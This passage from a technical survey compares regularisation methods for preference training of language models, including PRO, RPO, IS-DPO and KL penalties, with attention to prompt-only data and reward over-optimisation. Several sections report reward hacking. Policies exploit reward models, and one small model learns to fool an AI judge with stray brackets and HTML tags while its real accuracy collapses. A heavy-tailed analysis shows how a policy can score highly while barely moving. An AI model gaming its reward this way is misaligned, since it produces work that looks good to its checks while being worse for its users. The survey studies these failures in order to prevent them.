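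That total only weakly constrains a language model. Any long response has a tiny probability, so the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one before and after training. Nearly all of that probability could move to a single bad response without changing the loss. Guo and colleagues found $r_{\mathcal{H}}$ so close to zero that they set it to zero in all their reported experiments.

With that simplification, PRO keeps the probabilities of the two stored responses from moving too far from their reference values. If training could adjust each response separately, the loss for one pair would be lowest at $r_w=0.76$ and $r_l=-0.76$. With $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response would then be about 1,900 times as likely as under the reference, and the rejected one about 1,900 times less likely. DPO by itself has no such minimum. PRO therefore prevents the preferred response's probability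 from collapsing but, unlike HyPO, does not measure where the policy puts the rest of its probability.

Guo and colleagues first tested PRO with Pythia 6.9B on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. An AI judge compared the model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. During DPO training, responses became much longer and the win rate fell substantially, while length and win rate stayed roughly constant with PRO. Because the judge considered conciseness, the longer responses could themselves have lowered the win rate.

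They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and chose each method's best result over a range of $\beta$ values, which gave DPO a fairer chance than a single setting would.

| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.7% | 4.3% | 4.87 | 2.4% |
| DPO | 18.4% | 19.8% | 5.52 | 19.2% |
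| NCA | 17.2% | 13.4% | 6.03 | 26.4% |
| PRO | 20.2% | 19.6% | 6.06 | 29.0% |

PRO improved on DPO most clearly on MT-Bench and on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as a word limit. Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), which learns from each labelled response separately instead of only comparing the two, achieved much of the same improvement. Preventing the probabilities of both responses from falling together may therefore be enough for those gains, without any information about unseen responses.

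The strength of the regulariser mattered when good examples were scarce. Guo and colleagues tested a version of PRO that learns from responses marked good or bad, after discarding 99% of the good ones. The win rate was 5.6%, and the model often repeated meaningless text. Raising $\beta$ tenfold or a hundredfold did not solve the problem, but raising a separate weight on the regulariser from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%. The force from PRO's regulariser levels off as log ratios move apart, while the force from HyPO's penalty has no such limit, so a large push from the labels can overwhelm PRO's regulariser unless its weight is high enough.

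### Forward KL and supervised terms

Some methods add a forward KL penalty to DPO. Since the reference policy does not change, developers can generate the responses for this penalty once and reuse them, which takes less compute than HyPO's sampling. However, the penalty mainly discourages the policy from lowering the probability of responses the reference policy would generate. It discourages new responses only indirectly, because any probability they gain must come from other responses.

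In the three-response example, the reference gives the responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. One policy moves to (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), which favours the preferred response, and another drifts to (0.10, 0.02, 0.88). The forward KL is 1.2 nats for the first policy and 2.3 for the second, while the reverse KL is 0.6 and 3.1. Both penalties are lower for the better policy, but the gap is more than twice as large with reverse KL.

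A supervised term is simpler still. It adds ordinary imitation of the preferred response to the DPO loss. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) writes out a version called Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)}\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w)\big]$$

Of the two probabilities in the log ratio $\rho_\theta$, only the policy's depends on the weights being trained, so the added term simply raises the probability of the preferred response. Averaged over many examples, this is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the distribution that produced the preferred responses, which need not be the reference policy. The term also depends on labels, because it applies only to the response that people chose.

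In the three-response example, the supervised loss is 0.04 for the better policy and 2.30 for the drifting one, so a loss term on a stored response is enough to distinguish them. Such a term works less directly on a language model, where a preferred response has a tiny probability that can stay the same while a lot of probability moves between other responses.

Nguyen and colleagues compared RPO with DPO on the Anthropic dialogue data, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO's win rate was 66.5% and DPO's was 71.1%. RPO also did slightly worse on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. In a separate summarisation experiment with weak regularisation ($\beta=0.01$), RPO still drifted far from the reference and its quality declined during training.

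### Reweighting the stored pairs

Nguyen and colleagues' own method, IS-DPO, uses importance sampling, a way to estimate an average over one distribution with samples from another. It multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

A pair that the current policy would be more likely to write than the reference receives more weight. If the stored responses came from the reference policy, and the reference could produce everything the policy writes, the weighted average equals the average over pairs from the current policy. The method therefore approximates training on fresh responses without generating them. Because a few pairs can receive enormous weights, Nguyen and colleagues cap $w$ at a maximum. (The paper's formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, but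 its description requires the smaller.)

Importance sampling cannot reveal that the policy has drifted to a response the dataset lacks, because no stored pair will have a high weight to represent it. The method can still stop further drift. When both stored responses become a hundred times less likely, their pair's weight falls to one ten-thousandth of its earlier value, and the pair almost stops affecting the policy. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average ratio of policy to reference probability fell during training, and they compare the effect to stopping training early.

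The experiments used Reddit summaries, with a separate "golden" reward model that both supplied the labels and judged the results. With $\beta=0.01$, several methods reached their best win rate after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO kept its quality and stopped at a divergence of about 30 nats. With $\beta=0.1$, IS-DPO achieved a higher win rate than the other methods even though it moved further from the reference, so its advantage did not come only from moving less.

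On the Anthropic dialogues, IS-DPO won 74.0% of comparisons, about three percentage points more than DPO. Its gains were small on MT-Bench (5.44 compared with 5.39) and AlpacaEval (6.3% compared with 5.8%). Huang and colleagues' χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty on stored responses, did better than IS-DPO on AlpacaEval but worse on the other two tests.

### Costs and results compared

The experiments use different models, data and judges, so the figures below show each method's change from its own DPO baseline and cannot be used to rank the methods.

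| Method | Samples from the policy? | Cost compared with DPO | Results compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO | Yes | 4–5 hours instead of 1–2 for summaries; 18 instead of 3 for chat | Summary win rate up 4.3 and 6.1 points; reverse KL down 40% and 29% |
| PMLE | Yes | 6 hours instead of 3 for summaries | Summary win rate up 1.8 and 3.4 points; reverse KL down 51% and 56% |
| PRO | No | Negligible extra | Length-controlled AlpacaEval up 1.9 points; MT-Bench up 0.54 |
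| RPO | No | Negligible extra | Dialogue win rate down 4.6 points; MT-Bench down 0.10 |
| IS-DPO | No | Minimal extra | Dialogue win rate up 2.9 points; MT-Bench up 0.05 |

Nguyen and colleagues justify their method partly by the computation that sampled KL penalties require and by the penalties' sensitivity to settings such as $\lambda$, but they do not compare it with HyPO. Guo and colleagues do not compare PRO with HyPO either. These experiments therefore do not show how much the extra sampling improves quality over the methods that require less computation.

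PRO, RPO and IS-DPO take less compute, but they need stored responses and so cannot learn from a prompt that has none. HyPO could use such prompts if developers changed only the source of the prompts for the second part of each training step. Neither Song and colleagues nor *Beyond RLHF* made that change, since PMLE also trained on the preference dataset.

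## Changing which unlabelled prompts are used

Ivison and colleagues tested PPO with new prompts for the policy to respond to, keeping the starting model and the algorithm the same.

They started from TÜLU 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They also trained four reward models, one for each combination of two sizes (13 and 70 billion parameters) and two preference datasets. UltraFeedback has 60,908 labelled pairs. Mix combines UltraFeedback with five more datasets, including one on mathematics and one from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, for a total of about 260,000 pairs.

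In each PPO run, the policy generated one response to each prompt. The KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.05 with the smaller reward models and 0.0325 with the larger ones. Eleven benchmarks measured six kinds of ability, and the overall score is the average of the six ability scores.

### Prompts for a single skill

In the first experiment, Ivison and colleagues tried to improve performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared GSM8K's own training questions, mathematics prompts from other sources, and 20,000 randomly chosen UltraFeedback prompts. To find the mathematics prompts, they used a larger TÜLU 2 model to label the topics of prompts in UltraFeedback and in two collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-1M. They discarded the datasets' responses.

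When PPO used GSM8K's training questions as prompts with a 70B reward model, accuracy on the test questions rose from 46% before PPO to 62% in the best run. PPO on the full set of UltraFeedback prompts reached 58% with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, so much of the gain did not require the GSM8K questions. The training questions also closely resemble the test questions. The result is evidence that a model can learn a task through PPO on unlabelled prompts, which is a different benefit from preventing drift.

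Weaker reward models did not produce this benefit. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, training on prompts from outside UltraFeedback led to lower GSM8K accuracy than training on UltraFeedback prompts. The 13B Mix and 70B UltraFeedback reward models also did poorly with the mathematics prompts from other sources. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these reward models generalise poorly to prompts unlike those in their training data.

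Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They sampled 16 responses to each GSM8K test question from the starting model and kept the one that the 13B UltraFeedback reward model scored highest. This raised accuracy from 46% to 60.5%, so the reward model could rank the starting model's answers to mathematics questions fairly well. But PPO changes the policy's answers to increase their reward. The reward model's errors may therefore have come from unfamiliar responses as much as from unfamiliar prompts, in which case the policy drifted despite the KL penalty. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses during training would test this.

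### Prompts for general use

The second experiment aimed to improve mathematics and coding without losing other abilities. Ivison and colleagues added 20,000 mathematics prompts and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback's, then randomly cut the total back to 60,908, so about 40% of the mixed set came from the added prompts. Not all of these were new, because the researchers had searched UltraFeedback, among other sources, to find them. Each cell in the table gives the score with UltraFeedback prompts, followed by the score with the mixed set.

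| Reward model | Overall | GSM8K | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B UltraFeedback | 62.2 → 61.9 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 47.7 → 47.8 |
| 13B Mix | 61.6 → 60.9 | 51.0 → 50.5 | 46.8 → 43.8 |
| 70B UltraFeedback | 62.8 → 62.4 | 58.0 → 56.5 | 47.3 → 48.4 |
| 70B Mix | 61.8 → 61.1 | 51.5 → 52.0 | 46.1 → 44.9 |

The overall score fell with all four reward models, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. GSM8K accuracy and the coding scores each rose with two of the models and fell with two, and the average change in GSM8K accuracy was zero. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so any one of these differences could be noise, although the overall score fell in all four cases. Training on all the added prompts and all of UltraFeedback did not improve on these results.

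The same change was far more damaging when Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, Llama 3 8B, which they had fine-tuned on the TÜLU 2 data. They used the 70B UltraFeedback reward model.

| Ability | Before PPO | UltraFeedback prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.0 | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| Reasoning | 58.6 | 60.8 | 40.6 |
| Coding | 56.4 | 55.0 | 48.2 |
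| Truthfulness | 59.2 | 72.8 | 62.4 |
| Safety | 92.8 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| Instruction following | 42.6 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Overall | 61.3 | 65.8 | 58.9 |

With the mixed prompts, the model ended up worse overall than before PPO. Reasoning, which includes GSM8K, fell 18 points below its starting level, and coding fell by 8. The added prompts were supposed to improve these abilities. PPO also applied the KL penalty to responses to those prompts, but this did not prevent the decline.

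Ivison and colleagues do not investigate the cause. They used the same settings as for the 13B model, and they mention that PPO sometimes collapsed entirely when they trained for more than one pass through the prompts. The decline could therefore be the result of an unstable run rather than a typical effect of the mixed prompts. Repeating the run with different random seeds would help distinguish the two.

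### Two explanations for the losses

Ivison and colleagues suggest that the mathematics prompts did not help on GSM8K because the reward model may give unreliable scores on unfamiliar prompts. For the mixed set, they point out that UltraFeedback was already diverse, so replacing part of it with mathematics and code left less training on everything else. In a separate experiment, they trained models with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts from one original source at a time. Each source gave the best result in at least one kind of ability, which supports the view that the variety was useful.

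The loss of variety could plausibly account for a fall of half a point, but it explains the Llama 3 result poorly, because losing some useful prompts should reduce the gain from PPO, not push reasoning far below where it started. The reward-model explanation also has a problem, because the Mix reward models lost more with the mixed prompts (0.7 points) than the UltraFeedback ones did (0.3 and 0.4), despite having been trained on more mathematics and technical questions. The differences are small, though, and Ivison and colleagues suspect that the Stack Exchange labels were noisy.

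Developers could test the two explanations by making the reward on the added prompts accurate, either by checking mathematics answers with a program or by collecting labels for responses to the new prompts and retraining the reward model. If unreliable scores caused the losses, the losses should become gains. If the original pool was already diverse enough, an accurate reward should make little difference, and the same prompts should help more when added to a narrow pool.

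In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested part of this by keeping PPO's prompts fixed and changing the reward model's training data. They started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a later model in the TÜLU family, and took the PPO prompts from that family's preference data. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. PPO raised this to between 59.5 and 60.7 with nine good reward models whose training data included the Tulu preference data. It raised the average to 57.0 and 58.5 with two reward models trained only on Skywork, a preference dataset with different prompts.

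The Skywork-only reward models were not less accurate in general. They scored 66.7 and 65.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, whereas one of the nine others scored only 49.8 and still led to a PPO result of 60.2. Unfamiliar prompts therefore seem to have reduced the gain from PPO by about 40%. But the Tulu data also contains responses written by the starting model, so its reward models had an advantage on responses as well as prompts. Combining the two datasets avoided the loss and gave PPO results between 59.8 and 60.4.

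This supports the idea that reward models do worse on unfamiliar prompts. Tang and colleagues' bound includes a factor for this kind of mismatch. But the damage was much milder than in the Llama 3 run, since both Skywork-only reward models still improved the policy.

A mismatch between the base models of the reward model and the policy mattered more. Three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct rather than a Tulu model reached only 54.5 to 56.4, even though their training data covered the PPO prompts. Ivison and colleagues' Llama 3 policy also had a reward model from a different base, Llama 2. This mismatch cannot explain the collapse by itself, since the same reward model gave the best overall score in their study when the prompts came from UltraFeedback, but it could have made the reward model more fragile on other prompts.

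The quality of the reward also matters on new prompts from a familiar source. *C2* (2026) used 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts that its reward models had not trained on. The language model wrote eight responses to each prompt and was then trained with DPO on preference pairs that a reward model chose from them. Replacing a standard reasoning-based reward model with an improved one raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 6 points for a Tulu 3 model and 2.7 for a Qwen3 model.

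### Larger pools of prompts

If new prompts regularise the policy, a much larger pool might help. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200,000 prompts for training Zhipu AI's GLM4-9B. During training, the reward rose steadily, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly and then levelled off.

Hou and colleagues tracked scores during training and did not compare prompt pools of different sizes, so later prompts came after more optimisation against the same reward model. The plateau could mean that the policy had little left to learn from new prompts, or that the reward model's errors had begun to offset any benefit.

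Hou and colleagues found that reward models benefited from more labelled prompts. When they trained reward models on mathematics questions, adding questions worked better than adding solutions per question for the same amount of data. They recommend collecting as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model but only a moderate number of good ones for the policy.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made a more direct comparison at ByteDance. They added about five million new prompts to an original set of one million and trained a model of roughly 25 billion parameters with PPO. The overall score was 37.7 with either set. With the larger set, performance peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

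To find out why, they looked at the rewards. Their main reward model compared each response with a reference, which was a known correct answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model for other tasks. A score above 0.5 was supposed to mean that the policy's response was better than the reference. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read them, they found that many were worse than the reference and exploited the reward model. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

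Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. They added these to the original million and retrained. In a model of about 150 billion parameters, this selection raised the overall score on their harder test from 34.0 to 35.1. Teaching mathematics and coding before other subjects brought it to 35.4. Human evaluators gave the model with both changes a score of 67.6, compared with 64.4 for the original method.

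In the smaller model, performance fell when Shen and colleagues kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts rather than 10%. This fits the view that extra prompts do harm where the reward is easy to exploit. But the low-scoring prompts were also harder, so they may instead have helped because the policy had more to learn from them.

A small pool can be enough when the prompts suit the purpose. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used 7,500 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They trained models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. After a short fine-tuning stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 18.5 on three chat benchmarks. GRPO training raised the average to 35.8, and to 44.0 for a version that reasoned before answering. They found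 that varied and challenging prompts from real users worked better than simpler synthetic ones. Their stated objective has no KL penalty, so any advantage of these prompts under that objective came through the reward.

Gains on one kind of prompt also may not extend to others. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) trained one model on mathematics prompts with checkable answers and another on chat prompts with a reward model. Each transferred poorly to the other's tasks. Training either model further on the other set of prompts improved its performance on open-ended tasks, but the source of the reward changed along with the prompts.

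### Improving the reward instead

If the reward limits how much new prompts help, a reward model that generalises better should make them more useful. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained reward models to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model, which requires no human labels, and then fine-tuned them on human rankings. Reinforcement learning with these reward models raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 64.5% to 70.5%.

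This approach needs reference responses as well as prompts, because the reward model scores each response by comparing it with a reference. The main results also do not compare different pools of prompts, so they don't show whether better generalisation would have improved performance with a pool like Ivison and colleagues' mixed set.

Another option is to update the reward model as the policy changes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts it to the policy's latest responses after each pass of PPO. In experiments, this sped up training and improved the true reward compared with keeping the reward model fixed. Because the prompts did not change, the improvement is further evidence that unfamiliar responses can be a problem even on familiar prompts.

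### Separating the penalty from the reward

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, every new prompt added both a reward and a KL penalty, so the change in the overall score combines their effects. A fall of half a point could mean that the reward did slight harm and the penalty did nothing, or that a bad reward lowered the score by two points and the penalty raised it by one and a half. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that adding prompts to PPO reliably improves a model, but they do not rule out a useful regularising effect from the penalty.

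The mixed set also didn't give the policy more regularisation in total. Both sets contained 60,908 prompts with one response to each, so PPO computed the penalty on the same number of responses. The change moved about 40% of the penalty from UltraFeedback prompts to the added ones. A test of extra regularisation would keep all the original prompts and their rewards, and add new prompts that receive only the penalty.

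These studies also do not compare how far the policy drifts from the reference policy when trained on different sets of prompts. Ivison and colleagues report benchmark scores for each set but not the KL divergence from the reference. Hou and colleagues plot the divergence for PPO and GRPO, and GRPO moved further, but they do not plot it for different sets of prompts. Malik and colleagues compare only benchmark scores.

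Shen and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses. Entropy fell throughout ordinary training. With their selected prompts and revised training order, it stayed higher on creative writing and role-play but fell lower on mathematics and coding.

Entropy is a poor proxy for drift. If the reference gives three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, a policy that gives them 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49 has the same entropy, even though it produces a response that was rare under the reference almost half the time. Its reverse KL from the reference is 1.5 nats. Entropy can also fall for a good reason, such as the policy giving correct answers more consistently.

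In GRPO, if every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the reward gives the policy no direction in which to change. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) describes this problem in reasoning tasks with checkable answers. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the penalty still affects the policy on such prompts, so they act only as regularisers.

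Methods for selecting prompts usually try to avoid those whose responses all receive identical rewards. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts that offer a strong learning signal, but not their responses, and reuses the prompts later in training. This greatly reduced the number of such identical-reward prompts and raised accuracy faster at first, but the ordinary method eventually caught up. The comparison concerns learning speed, so it does not show whether the discarded prompts would have reduced drift.

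A more conclusive experiment would compare four runs that share the same training on the original prompts. Three would add the same new prompts, applying the reward alone to them, the penalty alone, or both, and the fourth would add none. The researchers would measure quality and KL divergence on prompts that none of the runs had used. Ivison and colleagues' comparison comes closest to comparing the run that applies both with the run that adds no prompts, except that most of their added prompts replaced original ones.

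## Making the penalty stronger, weaker or absent

If prompt-only data restrains a policy through the KL penalty, changing the penalty while keeping the prompts the same should change how far the policy drifts. It should also change response quality, unless the drift was harmless.

### True and proxy reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human judges, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels and used PPO to optimise GPT-3 policies against the proxies. Since the gold model could score any response, they could track the true reward throughout training.

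The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The peak comes at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ were three times $b$, for example, the gold score would peak at a divergence of about 55 nats and be back at its starting level by about 400.

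Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of these runs, but varied its strength in a separate set. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same as without a penalty. They compare the effect to stopping training early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

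The penalty therefore limited drift, as expected from the argument for prompt-only data, but a developer could have got the same quality from an earlier checkpoint. Gao and colleagues found that PPO's limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but could not explain why.

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fits the same curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score.

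Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $s$. If $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence allowed and $p$ the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

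$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

A looser KL limit helps only until $K$ reaches the logarithm of the amount of data. With $p=1$, the most generous case, $K$ reaches this point at 11.0 nats for 30,000 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the upper bound on the gain by about 10%.

The bound does not depend on unlabelled prompts and holds for every policy that learns about rewards only from the comparisons, so in this model no amount of prompt-only data can make up for missing labels. The model is pessimistic because its independence assumption means that a label gives no information about other responses. Still, the square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97–99% of the variation when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They optimised by picking or reweighting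 sampled responses, so the fit has not been shown to hold for PPO.

### Rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty averages over responses, so a very rare response adds little to it, even if its reward is enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can therefore fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence but are no better than the reference policy.

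Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ on the reference policy's responses. A new policy raises the share of responses with errors above some threshold $t$ to $10/t$, keeping relative probabilities the same within the groups above and below the threshold. Its average score is higher than the reference policy's by about 10 or more, whatever the threshold. The last column gives the divergence needed for the same change if the probability were instead $e^{-x}$, which is not heavy-tailed.

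| Threshold $t$ | Share under reference ($1/t^2$) | Share under new policy | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row, with $\beta=0.05$, the heavy-tailed policy gains at least 10 points while incurring a penalty of less than 0.0001. A person reading its responses would probably notice no change, since 9,999 in 10,000 are as before. With the exponential tail, the same gain always requires about 10 nats.

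Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty works when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The best policy's true quality then grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks, provided that quality has no upper bound. They doubt that errors are independent in practice. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but not the failure that Huang and colleagues proved for bounded rewards.

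Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing dangerous. A policy that produced the search's best result 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward while adding 13 nats of divergence. Aouad and colleagues' normal model fits well, which is indirect evidence of light tails. It is proven that the penalty can fail when rewards have heavy tails, but this has not yet been shown to cause failures in RLHF.

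### Recipes without a penalty

The first system to apply RLHF to language models adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, developers have since gone back to a small fixed $\beta$ or, in many recipes for reasoning models, dropped the penalty. These recipes mostly reward answers that a program has verified.

Further examples appear in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026).

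| Recipe | Penalty for leaving the reference | Reason or measured effect | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Removed | Better performance | Liu and colleagues |
| GLM-4.5, Olmo (2025) | Removed | Lets the policy move further from the base model | Ackermann and colleagues |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Removed | Faster improvement | Lambert |
| TMax (2026) | Tested, then set to zero | A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward | Lambert |
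| Kimi K2 to K3 | None, and no reference policy | Controls drift from the sampling policy instead | Lambert |
| A 2025 Kimi recipe | Kept | Training stability | Ackermann and colleagues |
| ProRL | Kept, with the reference reset periodically | Prevents overfitting and keeps long runs stable | Liu and colleagues |

The two Kimi entries may be about different models. TMax, which trains agents to use a computer terminal, comes from a team that includes Lambert and Ivison.

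Lambert explains the change partly by the growth of tool use. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and the policy in training may have been updated since the task began. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, instability was absent below five turns and increased beyond ten. Newer recipes therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between generation and training. This limits drift from the policy that generated the responses and needs no labels, but it does not keep the policy close to its starting point.

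### Checkers, judges and reward models

An exact checker scores every response correctly, even one very unlike the reference policy's. Drift therefore cannot lead the policy into a region where the reward is wrong, which removes one of the main reasons for the penalty. The penalty still limits improvement, most of all on hard problems. If correct answers earn a reward of 1, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, that raises a success rate of 1% to 99.6%, but a rate of one in a million only to about 2%.

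Drift can still make the scores from a learned reward unreliable, so the case for a penalty is stronger with this kind of reward. The penalty may fail anyway, as it did in the (N, K)-Puzzle.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with and without the penalty under three kinds of reward. The checker and the AI judge scored answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and the table gives accuracy on test questions. The judge was a small language model that could see the correct answer. The learned reward model scored answers to general instructions, and the table gives win rates against a set of reference answers.

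| Reward in training | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Checker | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

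With the checker, the penalty lowered accuracy by eight points in the smaller model and made little difference in the larger one. With the learned reward model, it raised the win rate by four to nine points. The penalty had its largest effect with the judge. Without it, the 1.5B model learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and HTML tags, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%.

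These results favour the penalty more than Gao and colleagues' did. In the experiments with a learned reward model, Ackermann and colleagues also stopped runs early based on the win rate on training prompts, so the penalty seems to have given a benefit that early stopping could not. But the models were small, and several of the figures come from a single run.

In the last column, a policy can do better still without any tie to the reference. Gradient regularisation penalises the squared size of the gradient of the average reward. This steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when their weights change slightly, on the theory that sharp peaks in a learned reward are often errors. Training computes this penalty on the policy's own unlabelled responses, so prompt-only data can support a regulariser other than KL. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could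 also favour a broad region in which the reward is wrong.

They also tested a moving reference, which Xu and colleagues also use in PPO. At regular intervals, the current policy becomes the new reference. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised the win rate of a 1B Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, but barely changed that of a 1.5B Qwen model (82.5% and 82.0%). In theory, training to the optimum with $i$ successive references gives the same policy as dividing $\beta$ by $i$. In practice, no fixed $\beta$ matched the moving reference, so the result also depends on the path that training takes.

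### What the code computes

A recipe may list a KL penalty that does something else in practice. The software estimates the divergence from samples, and developers use three common estimators. With $\rho$ for the log ratio of policy to reference probability, they are

$$k_1=\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\rho^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\rho}-1+\rho$$

Developers either subtract the estimate from the reward, as InstructGPT's developers did, or add it to the loss and let the software differentiate it. Either method gives each sampled response a weight, which lowers the response's probability if positive and raises it if negative. The correct weight for reverse KL is $\rho$. The table treats a whole response as one unit and includes the training behaviour that Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

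| Estimator and place | Weight | Response 100 times as likely as under the reference | Response one-hundredth as likely | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward | $\rho$ | 4.6 | −4.6 | Stable |
| $k_1$ in loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | Often unstable |
| $k_2$ in loss | $\rho$ | 4.6 | −4.6 | Not tested |
| $k_3$ in loss | $1-e^{-\rho}$ | 0.99 | −99 | Stable |
| $k_3$ in reward | $e^{-\rho}-1+\rho$ | 3.6 | 94 | Partial or total collapse |

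With $k_1$ in the loss, every response has the same weight, so the average push is zero. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* describes this error. With $k_3$ in the reward, the push is strongest against responses that have already become rare, which makes them even rarer.

GRPO, the algorithm behind many reasoning models, puts $k_3$ in the loss. Training is stable, but the weight never exceeds 1. If the policy writes a response once in a hundred samples and the reference policy would write it once in a million, the correct weight is 9.2, but GRPO's is 1. Shah and colleagues show that this form is equivalent to a forward KL penalty on each token. Such a penalty only weakly discourages the out-of-distribution responses that prompt-only data is supposed to catch, so a GRPO run with a penalty is a poor test of the argument.

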